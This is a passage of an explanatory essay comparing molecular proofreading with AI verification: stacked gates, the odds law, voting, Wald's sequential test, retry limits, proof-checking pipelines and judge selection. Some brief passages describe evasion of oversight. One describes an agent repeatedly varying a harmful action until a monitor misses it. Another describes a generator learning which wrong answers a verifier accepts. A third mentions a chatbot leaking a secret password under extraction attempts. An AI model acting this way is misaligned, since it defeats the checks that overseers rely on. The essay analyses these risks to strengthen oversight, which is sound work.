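T cells, which detect infections, face a similar problem. Their receptors bind fragments of protein on the surface of other cells, and a foreign fragment typically stays bound for about ten seconds, compared with one second for one of the body's own. While a fragment is bound, enzymes add phosphate groups to the receptor one after another. If the fragment falls off too early, the receptor loses these groups and the process starts again. T cells respond within one to five minutes, with an error rate between one in 10,000 and one in a million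 (Cui and Mehta, 2018, *Optimality in kinetic proofreading and early T-cell recognition*). If they spent no energy on this process, the tenfold difference in binding time would limit them to about one error in ten.

If each step cuts the error rate by at most a factor of ten, the T cell needs at least four steps for one error in 10,000 and six for one in a million. Cui and Mehta's model has four steps, a number they chose for the model and did not measure in cells. When they tried many random combinations of reaction rates, they found a region where the network was fast, accurate and used little energy, and real T cells appear to operate within it. Outside that region, going slower sometimes increased the error. A fragment occasionally binds directly to a receptor in a late state, bypassing the earlier checks, and in a very slow network these bindings produce most of the signals.

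The best number of steps also depends on what triggers the response. Li and Chou (2024), in *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading*, found that if the T cell responds to the first completed signal, longer proofreading can reduce errors exponentially but slows the response. If the response depends instead on how many signaling molecules build up while the two cells are in contact, performance peaks at two steps, because a longer chain makes the count noisier.

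### When proofreading saves time

All of this assumes that an error doesn't slow down the work that follows. In DNA copying it does, because a wrong base fits poorly on the template and can make adding the next base up to 1,000 times slower. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (Ravasio, Husain and colleagues, 2024) added this stalling to a standard proofreading model. When errors were common enough, the more accurate polymerases were also faster.

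In an invented example, a polymerase takes one second per base and gets one base in 100 wrong, and each error stalls it for 1,000 seconds. Stalls then add an average of ten seconds per base, for a total of 11 seconds. If proofreading doubles the basic copying time but reduces errors to one in 10,000, the total falls to 2.1 seconds per base.

Ravasio and colleagues were studying mutation rates when they noticed that error-prone polymerases copied more slowly, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*. In later simulations, polymerases that evolved under selection for speed alone developed proofreading. The team also plotted existing data on 213 variants of a viral polymerase, whose error rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and found that the more accurate variants tended to be faster. The measure of speed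 was indirect, since it also reflected how long a polymerase stays on the DNA before falling off.

Earlier experiments mostly found the usual trade-off, but they compared only a few variants. Ravasio and colleagues argue that such comparisons can mislead. A natural enzyme is already well adapted, so most changes move it further from the Pareto front, and two variants may show a trade-off that the front as a whole doesn't have.

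Biswas and Mahadevan (2026), in *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy*, worked out when a small amount of proofreading reduces errors and when it also saves time. It reduces errors if, on average, a wrong unit delays the next step longer than a right one. If these stalls are much longer than everything else, it also saves time whenever fewer than half of the added units are wrong. With a higher error rate, it saves time only if stalls vary enough in length, because discarding a unit often leads to another stall. In the standard T-cell model, which has no such stalls, more frequent unbinding always slows the average response.

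### Why the models disagree

Another reason that speed and accuracy can go together is that right and wrong molecules may differ in how fast they react as well as in how firmly they bind. *Thermodynamics of accuracy in kinetic proofreading* (Rao and Peliti, 2015) compares the effects of these two differences. If an enzyme has no proofreading and wrong molecules bind less firmly by 3 thermal units, 4.7% of its products are wrong when it works very slowly. If binding is the only difference, speeding the enzyme up pushes the error toward 50%. But if right molecules also face an entry barrier 6 units lower, speeding it up pushes the error down toward 0.25%, because they enter much faster and the enzyme uses them before they can leave. The faster process dissipates more energy.

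Results also depend on which reaction rates can vary in a model. Rao and Peliti found that adding proofreading cycles increased both time and dissipation at the same error rate, which seems to contradict Chiuchiu and colleagues. The results probably differ because Rao and Peliti tuned each network for its lowest possible error and then varied only the final step's rate, while Chiuchiu and colleagues also adjusted the other rates for each target error rate. A long chain tuned for its lowest error wastes time and energy when the target is higher.

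Yu and colleagues treat speed as separate from the trade-off between error and wasted fuel. Error and waste depend on the relative rates of competing reactions. Speed also depends on how long molecules stay in each state, so in theory it can change while the other two stay the same. *Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading* (2024) reports a similar result for a different scheme, where speed did not depend on error until error reached its minimum and speed dropped to zero. In real cells, limits such as the time molecules take to drift into place make the three quantities depend on one another again.

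### What applies to other checking systems

The energy limits on accuracy in cells give no useful estimate of how much computation an AI check needs. Sartori and Pigolotti (2015), in *Thermodynamics of Error Correction*, used the second law to derive the minimum entropy, a measure of dissipation, that a copying process must produce for each wrong unit it incorporates. Reducing the error rate for DNA from the 1% they estimate at equilibrium to the observed one in a billion requires at least 16 units of entropy per wrong base. Averaged over a billion bases, this minimum is almost zero, and effective proofreading produces far more. An AI check that runs a 500-watt processor for two seconds uses about ten billion trillion times as much energy as splitting one ATP releases. The computation the check needs depends on the model, the hardware and the difficulty of judging the output.

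A molecule has to pass its checks in order, so each one adds time, but several AI verifiers can examine the same output at once. A second AI check may therefore add computation but little delay.

The steep rise in time and energy near the minimum error rate does have a counterpart in AI oversight. Many verifiers score an output and accept it if the score is high enough. When the scores of correct and incorrect outputs overlap, raising the threshold to catch the last errors also rejects more and more correct outputs, much as the ribosome discards correct tRNAs. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because it can reject every invalid proof without rejecting valid ones.

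Pareto fronts, and the warning about comparing too few designs, apply to any system with several measurable quantities to minimize. An engineer who changes one setting in a well-tuned pipeline will usually make something worse, even if a different combination of gates would be both faster and more accurate. Checking can also save time when errors cause delays later, for example if an AI agent builds more code on top of a bug and has to rewrite it all. But many AI errors cause no visible delay, and catching those only makes the task take longer.

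## How independent gates multiply the odds

The arithmetic of molecular proofreading applies almost unchanged to AI gates. In the ribosome, each check multiplies the odds that a tRNA is the right one by 1/*f*. Aksu proves the same rule for any generator and verifier and calls it the odds law.

### Deriving the Odds Law

Suppose a generator gives a correct answer with probability *p*. A gate accepts correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. Out of everything the generator produces, a share *p*β is correct and gets through, and a share (1 − *p*)α is wrong and gets through. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

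*p*β / ((1 − *p*)α) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (β / α)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The first factor on the right is the odds before the check, and the second is the gate's likelihood ratio, Λ.

A second gate sees only the answers that the first accepted, so its starting odds are already higher. If the two gates are conditionally independent, the second accepts these survivors at its usual rates, and it multiplies the odds by its own Λ. After *k* gates with the same likelihood ratio, the odds are

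(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × Λ^*k*

Once most released answers are correct, the share that are wrong is roughly one divided by the odds of being correct. Each further gate therefore divides the error rate by about Λ, so the error rate falls exponentially with the number of gates. With Λ = 3 and a generator that is right half the time, seven gates bring the error rate below one in 1,000, and 13 bring it below one in a million. A generator that is right only one time in ten starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs two more gates to reach the same error rates.

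A gate raises the odds only if its Λ is above 1. At Λ = 1, it accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so it rejects answers at random, and even a hundred such gates leave the odds unchanged. Aksu points out that a gate with Λ below 1 is more useful than one at exactly 1, because an operator can reverse its verdicts. If a gate accepts 30% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, releasing only the answers it rejects gives a likelihood ratio of 7.

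In *Maestro Order*, Aksu (2026) simulated stacks of gates and found that their precision matched the formula to within 0.4 percentage points. But the simulation drew each gate's verdict independently, so the match confirms the algebra and the code but cannot show that real AI verifiers reach their verdicts independently.

### A worked example with costs

Take a generator that is right half the time and gates with α = 0.3 and β = 0.9, so that Λ = 3. The gates run one after another, checking stops at the first rejection, and the generator then draws a fresh candidate. Here is what happens to 1,000 candidates in a stack of three gates:

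1. The first gate checks all 1,000. It accepts 450 of the 500 correct ones and 150 of the 500 wrong ones.
2. The second gate checks those 600, and accepts 405 correct and 45 wrong.
3. The third gate checks those 450, and accepts on average 364.5 correct and 13.5 wrong.

The stack releases 378 answers, of which 96.4% are correct. It took 1,000 generations and 1,000 + 600 + 450 = 2,050 checks to get them, or 2.6 generations and 5.4 checks per released answer. The same steps give the other rows:

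| Gates | Odds | Precision | Candidates that pass | Generations per release | Checks per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 98.8% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 29.6% | 3.4 | 9.3 |

Going from three gates to five cuts the share of wrong answers from 3.6% to 0.4% and requires less than one extra generation and about four extra checks. The calculation assumes that every new candidate has the same 50% chance of being right. This is false when the generator cannot solve some of the questions.

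Precision depends only on Λ, but the computation required depends heavily on β. A stricter gate that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones also has Λ = 3, so five of them also reach 99.6%. But they need 820 generations per released answer, because a correct answer has only about one chance in 400 of passing all five. In the long run, each tenfold reduction in error takes about two more gates of either kind. This raises the number of generations by about 25% with the lenient gates and by a factor of about 12 with the strict ones. Aksu's result that the number of gates grows only logarithmically therefore approximates the growth in total computation only when β is near 1.

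Waiting time is a separate quantity. Suppose a generation takes ten seconds, a check takes two, and the operator wants the precision of five gates.

| Schedule | Generations | Checks | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at a time, stopping at a rejection | 3.4 | 9.3 | 52 seconds |
| All five checks at once on each candidate | 3.4 | 16.9 | 40 seconds |
| Ten candidates at once, with all five checks at once on each | 10 | 50 | 12 seconds |

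The first two rows give averages per released answer. The third describes a single batch, which has a 97% chance of containing at least one answer that passes. The batch uses three times as many generations and five times as many checks as the first schedule, and takes less than a quarter of the time.

### How closely gates match molecular checks

| In a cell | In AI checking | Match |
|---|---|---|
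| Discrimination factor *f* | α/β, or 1/Λ | Exact for a single kind of error |
| Energy | Computation | Loose |
| Reaction time | Delay | Loose |
| Released molecule | Discarded answer | Exact for counting waste, loose for what happens next |
| Perfect mimic | Blind spot | Exact in effect, loose in cause |

Both *f* and α/β are the rate at which wrong items pass divided by the rate at which right items pass, so the formulas are the same. *Experimental demonstration of kinetic proofreading inherited in ligation-based information replication* (Aoyanagi, Magi and Toyabe, 2025) tested the multiplication with DNA. An enzyme joined three short strands along a template in two steps, and half of the middle strands carried two wrong letters. The team measured the ratio of wrong to right products for each step alone and for the whole process. The overall ratio was close to the two single-step ratios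 multiplied together.

They then put the wrong letters in an end strand. The second step joined right and wrong strands almost equally well, because the mutation was far from the joint. The whole process did about as well as the first step alone, as expected when the second check has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The match is exact only when there is one kind of error. *f* describes one kind of wrong molecule, but α averages over many kinds of wrong answer, so α rises as each gate removes the ones that are easier to catch.

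Checking in cells uses energy on work that is later thrown away, and checking in AI oversight uses computation in the same way. *Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (2026) describes how checking stages could be added to a model of polymer copying, where each stage would use fuel and slow the copying in return for a possibly lower error rate. The analogy is loose because a cell's fuel keeps the checks in order, while an AI gate uses computation to do the judging itself. It is weaker still for delay, since AI gates can run in parallel, as in the table above.

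Discarded answers are counted the same way as futile cycles. The five-gate stack discards 2.4 candidates for each one it releases, of which 0.7 are correct. Unlike a rejected tRNA, a rejected answer cannot be tried again.

A blind spot defeats repeated checks just as a perfect mimic does. Rejection does not change a molecule, but a generator trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn which wrong answers pass. Aksu shows that the law still holds in that case if α is the highest rate at which any generator could get wrong answers accepted. That rate is zero for a sound proof checker, but it may be close to β for an AI judge, in which case the gate adds nothing.

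### Voting

Voting needs only the generator, whereas a gate also needs a verifier. The generator answers the same question several times, and the system releases the most common answer. The attempts can all run at once, so voting takes about as long as generating a single answer.

With two possible answers, voting helps only if the generator is right more than half the time. Below that, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With more than two possible answers, the right one has to be the most common, but it doesn't need a majority. Enough gates can make the right answer likely from any starting odds above zero, even if the generator is usually wrong.

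Voting is inefficient when the generator is barely better than chance. If the generator is right 55% of the time and the target is one error in 1,000, Aksu's formula gives about 1,400 votes, but this is a cautious bound and the actual number is closer to 950. Five gates with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 reach the same target with about 19 calls, counting generations and checks.

This comparison favors gates because it pairs a weak generator with a fairly good verifier. If the generator is right 90% of the time, five votes raise that to 99.1%. Voting requires answers that a program can match with one another, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice questions but not for essays, since good essays on the same topic will all be different.

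### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Requiring every gate to accept is a crude way to use their verdicts, because one rejection overrides any number of acceptances. A rejection, like an acceptance, changes the odds that an answer is correct by a specific factor. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, a gate rejects 10% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so a rejection divides the odds by 7, while an acceptance multiplies them by 3.

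A system can therefore update the odds after each check and stop once they are high or low enough. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced this method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in 1945. Suppose the system starts at even odds, releases an answer when the odds reach 99 to 1, and discards it when they fall to 1 to 99. It will release an answer after five straight acceptances, discard one after three straight rejections, and run more checks if the verdicts are mixed. With these gates, the test takes about six checks on average and makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time. A system that fixed the number of checks in advance would need 12 to do as well.

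In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended Wald's test to a choice among several language models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. They count money and waiting time separately, and allow the penalty for waiting to grow faster than the wait itself. The best policy may have to use every available model, but as the required confidence rises, a policy with at most two models comes close to it. One model is the most efficient at confirming that an answer is right and the other at confirming that it is wrong, and the system queries whichever fits the current evidence. When each verdict carries little information, the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan.

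These results assume that queries are independent, even when they put the same question to the same model. If the model tends to repeat the same error on that question, ten identical verdicts provide little more evidence than one, and the running total will greatly overstate how much confidence is justified.

Wald's test can also shorten a vote. *ConSol* (2025) applies it to the two most common answers and stops sampling once one is clearly ahead. For panels of checkers, Watts and Sokol suggest the simpler approach of asking them one at a time and stopping once the approval threshold is met or can no longer be reached.

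Stopping early saves computation but often takes longer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) compared several stopping rules with generating 16 answers in parallel, and the parallel version finished first. One rule, which stops when it estimates that the leading answer will win, also changed 22 of 1,200 results on a multiple-choice benchmark and lowered accuracy by 0.75 percentage points.

### A million steps without an error

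*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils the solution.

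MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate call for every vote on every move. Each call gave the model the rules, a working strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept collecting votes on each step until one answer led every other by three votes.

The Odds Law explains why a lead of three is enough. Suppose that a single vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Each vote for an answer then multiplies its odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount, so only the lead matters. When an answer wins by *k* votes, the odds that it is right are

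(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*

This is Wald's test again, with the boundary set at a lead of *k*. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a system without voting would make about 1,000 errors over the puzzle. Voting until one answer leads by two would give it about a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

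The full run had no errors. The first three votes, which ran in parallel, decided most steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially.

Several features of the design kept the errors nearly independent. Each call saw only what it needed for one move, so confusion in one answer could not spread to the next through a long transcript. The votes came from separate random samples. The team also discarded, rather than repaired, any response longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format. The error rate rose to around 10% past about 700 tokens, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter responses.

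Before the full run, the team had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This rules out heavy overlap between the two runs' errors, but not a smaller amount. If each run contained only ten or so errors, there could easily be no overlap even if one error in ten tended to repeat.

Errors in the full run did show some correlation. When the team counted long and badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two that independence would predict. Discarding those responses removed many of these double errors. One step still took 18 votes. In two of the wrong responses the team published for that step, the model misread which end of a list was the top of the peg and proposed the same illegal move.

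*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's voting as random redundancy, as opposed to checks that establish an answer by logic. Random redundancy suits this puzzle unusually well because every step has one right answer, a program can compare the votes exactly, and the prompt already contains the strategy. If the model had usually been wrong on a step, more votes would have confirmed the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of carrying out a plan and leave the harder problem of devising one to later work.

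### Failure rates in a checked chatbot

Watts and Sokol combined voting with gates: the generator tries again if too few of the identical checkers on a panel approve its response.

Watts and Sokol tested this on two tasks, each with a single prompt. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it, and it leaked information in 11 of 50 trials. To measure the checkers, they had each of these responses checked 50 times.

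| | Algebra | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Approval rate for good responses (β) | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Approval rate for bad responses (α) | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of one approval (Λ) | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Responses generated for 1,000 releases | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Bad responses among those released | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The last two rows come from a trial with six checkers per response. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their formulas produce their predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the formulas give about 4% and 0.4%. In the algebra task, each released answer took 6.6 times as much computation as an unchecked one.

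The claim that failure falls exponentially as computation increases comes from a proof and from projections based on the 50 checks per response. The simpler projection assumes that all bad responses are equally likely to be approved, in which case a tenfold reduction in failures takes about as much computation as 3.8 extra unchecked responses in the algebra task and 3.5 in the password task. The more careful projection gives each sampled response its own approval rate, and the figures rise to 9.9 and 13.4. They rise because some bad responses are unusually likely to be approved, and these make up a growing share of what gets through as the threshold rises.

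The checkers' errors were partly independent because no checker saw the others' verdicts and because random sampling made their reasoning vary. In the algebra task, the checkers also saw only the problem and the final answer, so they didn't see the user's insistence on a wrong answer, which had misled the generator. But all six judged the same response, so their verdicts were independent only for a given response, not for bad responses in general.

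The proof requires that the response with the highest approval rate be a good one. If it is, stricter panels can make failures as rare as the operator likes. Under the careful projection, reaching one failure in a trillion takes 109 times the computation of an unchecked response for the algebra task and 160 times for the password task. These figures extrapolate far beyond the measured rates of 15.6% and 3.2%, and they rest on samples of 100 and 50 responses. If the generator writes a particular bad response once in 1,000 attempts and the checkers nearly always approve it, that response would probably not have appeared in either sample. It alone would keep the failure rate many orders of magnitude above one in a trillion.

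## When rejected answers are generated again

When a gate rejects an answer, the system can either abstain or ask the generator for another answer and check that one too. Retrying is attractive because the generator may get the question right the second time, and gates sometimes reject correct answers.

The calculations for independent gates used the same probability of being right for every new answer, but a generator can solve some questions and not others. The questions it can solve tend to leave the retry loop quickly, while those it can't solve stay in, and each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the gates.

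### Two kinds of question

Suppose a generator gets half of all questions right 90% of the time and never solves the other half. A gate accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With 1,000 questions and one attempt at each:

- On the 500 solvable questions, the generator gives 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The gate accepts 405 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones.
- On the 500 unsolvable questions, it gives 500 wrong answers, and the gate accepts 50.

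The system releases 460 answers, of which 88% are correct. If it instead retries each question until an answer passes, it eventually releases an answer to every question. About 494 of the solvable questions get a correct answer, but all 500 unsolvable questions get a wrong one, so precision falls to 49%. Without the gate, precision would have been 45%.

Adding gates doesn't solve the problem if retries are unlimited. The table compares one gate with three conditionally independent gates for a system that abstains once it reaches the retry limit.

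| Attempts allowed | Precision, one gate | Precision, three gates | Questions answered, three gates | Average attempts per question, three gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 99.8% | 33% | 1 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 99.7% | 48% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 59.8% | 99.0% | 50% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 49.4% | 91.3% | 55% | 48 |
| 1,000 | 49.4% | 61.3% | 82% | 317 |
| Unlimited | 49.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 501 |

On an unsolvable question, the chance of releasing a wrong answer is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the gates' combined false-accept rate, as long as that product is small. Ten attempts therefore cancel the benefit of one gate with α = 0.1. Unlimited retries also waste computation, since more than 99% of the attempts in the last row go to questions the generator can't solve.

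A few retries are still worthwhile. With three gates and one attempt, the system answers only a third of the questions, because the gates often reject correct answers. Allowing three attempts recovers most of these correct answers with almost no loss of precision.

Each rejection is also evidence that the question is unsolvable. Three gates reject about 34% of attempts at a solvable question and 99.9% of attempts at an unsolvable one. After one rejection, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the question is unsolvable, and after five they are about 200 to 1. An answer that passes on the seventh attempt is about as likely to be wrong as right, and one that passes on the tenth has a 4% chance of being right. A limit of five attempts would therefore be better than ten here, because it would raise precision to 99.5% and lose only about two correct answers per 1,000 questions.

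An operator who looks only at averages will miss this. Aksu gives formulas for a gate that retries up to a limit and then abstains, but they assume every attempt has the same chance of passing. In this example, three gates accept 33% of first attempts. With that average, the formulas predict the system will answer 98% of questions within ten attempts, but it actually answers 50%.

The example assumes that the gates judge each wrong answer afresh. If the generator always gives the same wrong answer to a question and the gate always gives the same verdict on it, retrying changes nothing. One such gate would accept wrong answers to 10% of the unsolvable questions on the first attempt and reject the rest every time, so precision would stay near 90% however many retries the system allowed.

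The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that keeps trying an action after a monitor blocks it. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and judges each variation independently, an agent that tries 100 variations has a 63% chance of getting one through. A system can guard against this by counting rejections and handing the case to a person after the first few.

### When a cell runs short of the right amino acid

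A ribosome also retries when it rejects a tRNA, by waiting for the next one. Normally the right tRNA arrives soon. But if the cell runs out of the amino acid that a codon calls for, the codon is much like an unsolvable question. In the ribosome model described earlier, the error ratio is proportional to the number of wrong tRNAs for each right one, so making the right tRNA 100 times scarcer would raise errors from the normal 2.7 per 10,000 right amino acids to 2.7 per 100.

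The 1976 experiment on the enzyme that loads isoleucine onto tRNA is an extreme case of this, because some of the test tubes contained valine and no isoleucine. Valine built up on the tRNA only when a protein shielded the loaded tRNA from later editing. A check that continues after release can remove some of the errors that get through on retries.

The effect also occurs in living cells. Biologists found in the 1970s that starving *E. coli* of one amino acid can make it substitute another more often. Normal cells limit these errors with an alarm molecule that slows protein synthesis, which keeps demand for the scarce amino acid closer to the supply. Mutants that cannot produce this molecule when starved make many more errors.

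Unlike a ribosome, an AI system can give up on one question and still answer the others. A ribosome can't leave a codon blank and go on to the next, so it must wait, accept a wrong amino acid or abandon the whole protein.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on two sets of short programming tasks. Each task came with a few tests, which served as the gate. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether the accepted programs were correct.

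Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of retries.

The team then scored each correct release as a gain of 1, each wrong release as a loss and each abstention as zero. With a loss of 4 for each wrong release, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though attempts carried no penalty. If the loss was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

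The reason is the same as in the invented example. Stroebl and colleagues described 58% of tasks as easy for Llama 3.1 8B and 42% as hard, and the model solved the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accepted all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. Those values imply that a program that passes the tests is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong release does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

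The share of wrong releases rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the team could not explain the difference.

On three code benchmarks, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the false-accept rate rises with the generator's capability, so a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. A weaker model can still release more errors, because it writes more wrong programs to begin with. The paper also derives an exact formula for the chance of releasing a correct answer. If the generator is right with probability *p* on a particular question and makes *N* attempts, that chance is

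(*p*β / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)α

Here *s* is the chance that a single attempt passes. The first factor is the precision on that question, and more attempts can bring the product closer to it but never above it. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes.

According to this formula, more attempts never reduce success. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but the two use different scoring. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, just like a wrong answer, so the system loses nothing by guessing. Stroebl and colleagues treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The right retry limit therefore depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, and for most oversight tasks it is much worse.

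Iyengar's data also show how much real questions vary in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

With enough attempts, the generator produces at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, even if it is rarely right on some of them. But a weak gate can't reliably pick out the correct answer. If the generator is right once in 1,000 attempts, 99% of the answers released by a gate with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 will be wrong.

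Retrying with a different model may not help much either, because models often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80.

Iyengar suggests measuring the generator and verifier on a small set of questions with known answers, then using the results to choose the number of attempts and checks, instead of following a fixed rule. In tests on seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

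### Proofs that must pass every check

Mathematical proofs are a good test of strict retry loops, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. One model does all the work:

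1. It writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
2. Under a separate set of instructions, it acts as a grader and lists errors and gaps.
3. It can review the list to remove mistaken complaints, and then corrects the proof.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks out of five, and gives up if serious problems keep turning up.

With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the system solved five of the six problems from 2025. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and picked the best one themselves, they scored 21% to 38%. In an independent test on a university contest, the system raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58% to 95%.

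Even if the first proof passes, the loop needs at least seven calls to the model: one to write the proof, one to improve it and five to check it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, or about 230,000 across seven calls. Harder problems need more rounds, and the team ran the whole procedure several times to get a correct solution.

Huang and Yang report that the grader seldom missed serious errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They did not measure how often this was true.

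*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used far more checking. Its system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it selects the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques from its checks, and writes a corrected proof for each of the 512 pairs. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every new proof gets 64 checks, a search that runs all 16 rounds takes about 8,000 proofs and 530,000 checks for one problem.

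The system fully solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The system's own checks passed the fully solved problems and usually found the real flaws in its proofs for the others, so they were generally a good guide to when it should abstain. But it fully solved only 20 problems, and even if every proof that passed was correct, a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14%.

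The protection from the 64 checks depends on how easy the flaw is to detect. The table assumes that each check of a given proof has the same independent chance of detecting the flaw.

| Chance that one check notices the flaw | Flawed proofs that pass 5 checks | Flawed proofs that pass 64 checks | Number that pass out of 8,000 flawed proofs with 64 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.00006% | 0.005 |
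| 10% | 59% | 0.12% | 9 |
| 5% | 77% | 3.8% | 300 |
| 1% | 95% | 53% | 4,200 |

A flaw that one in five checks would notice has almost no chance of surviving the full search, but one that only one in ten would notice could get through several times if the system kept producing it. The rule can also reject most correct proofs. If each check wrongly objects to 5% of them, only about 4% will pass all 64 checks.

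Later work tried to get the same benefit with less computation. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also rejected a proof if any check found a flaw, but varied what each check examined. The first check reads the whole proof. If the proof passes, two more checks each focus on one half, then four each focus on a quarter, and so on. The early checks reject proofs with obvious errors, so only the remaining proofs get a close reading.

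On 1,000 proofs graded by people, this method reduced GPT-5-mini's false-accept rate from about 34% to 18%, while its true-accept rate fell from 92% to 85%. The likelihood ratio rose from 2.7 to 4.6. Some of the apparent false rejects were errors by the human graders. When the team reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and people had marked correct, nine had serious errors and nine had minor ones. Of 20 such rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense.

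The team then used Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 IMO problems, which are worth 42 points in total:

| Method | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without checks | 13 | 129,000 |
| Retries with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Retries with checks of smaller and smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

Checking in parts scored higher than repeating the same check and used a quarter fewer tokens, counting input tokens for less because they are cheaper. But there were only six problems, so one can change the ranking. Most of the gain over unchecked answers came from one problem, and on another, both checking methods scored lower than the single attempt.

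### Picking the answer a judge likes best

Many systems generate a batch of answers, have a judge score each one and release the one with the highest score. This can make results worse even on a single question, which doesn't happen when a system releases the first answer to pass a gate.

In an invented example, the correct answer to a question is 10. The generator's guesses follow a bell curve centered on 9, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge mistakenly rates guesses by how close they are to 12 and picks the closest. With a few guesses, this bias helps because it pulls the choice up from 9 toward 10. With more guesses, the judge can find one past 10 and closer to 12.

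| Guesses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 |

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, worked out the mathematics of a similar model with many input variables. More samples keep reducing the error if the judge's scoring is close enough to the truth. If the scoring is far off, the error falls at first and then rises, so there is a best number of samples. With a poor judge, it can also help to choose an answer partly at random, favoring high scores without always taking the highest.

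Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school math problems. As the number of samples grew, the error reached a minimum and then rose with a weak judge, but kept falling almost steadily with a judge trained to check each step of the reasoning. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative, since the parameters of their theoretical model have no direct counterparts in a language model.

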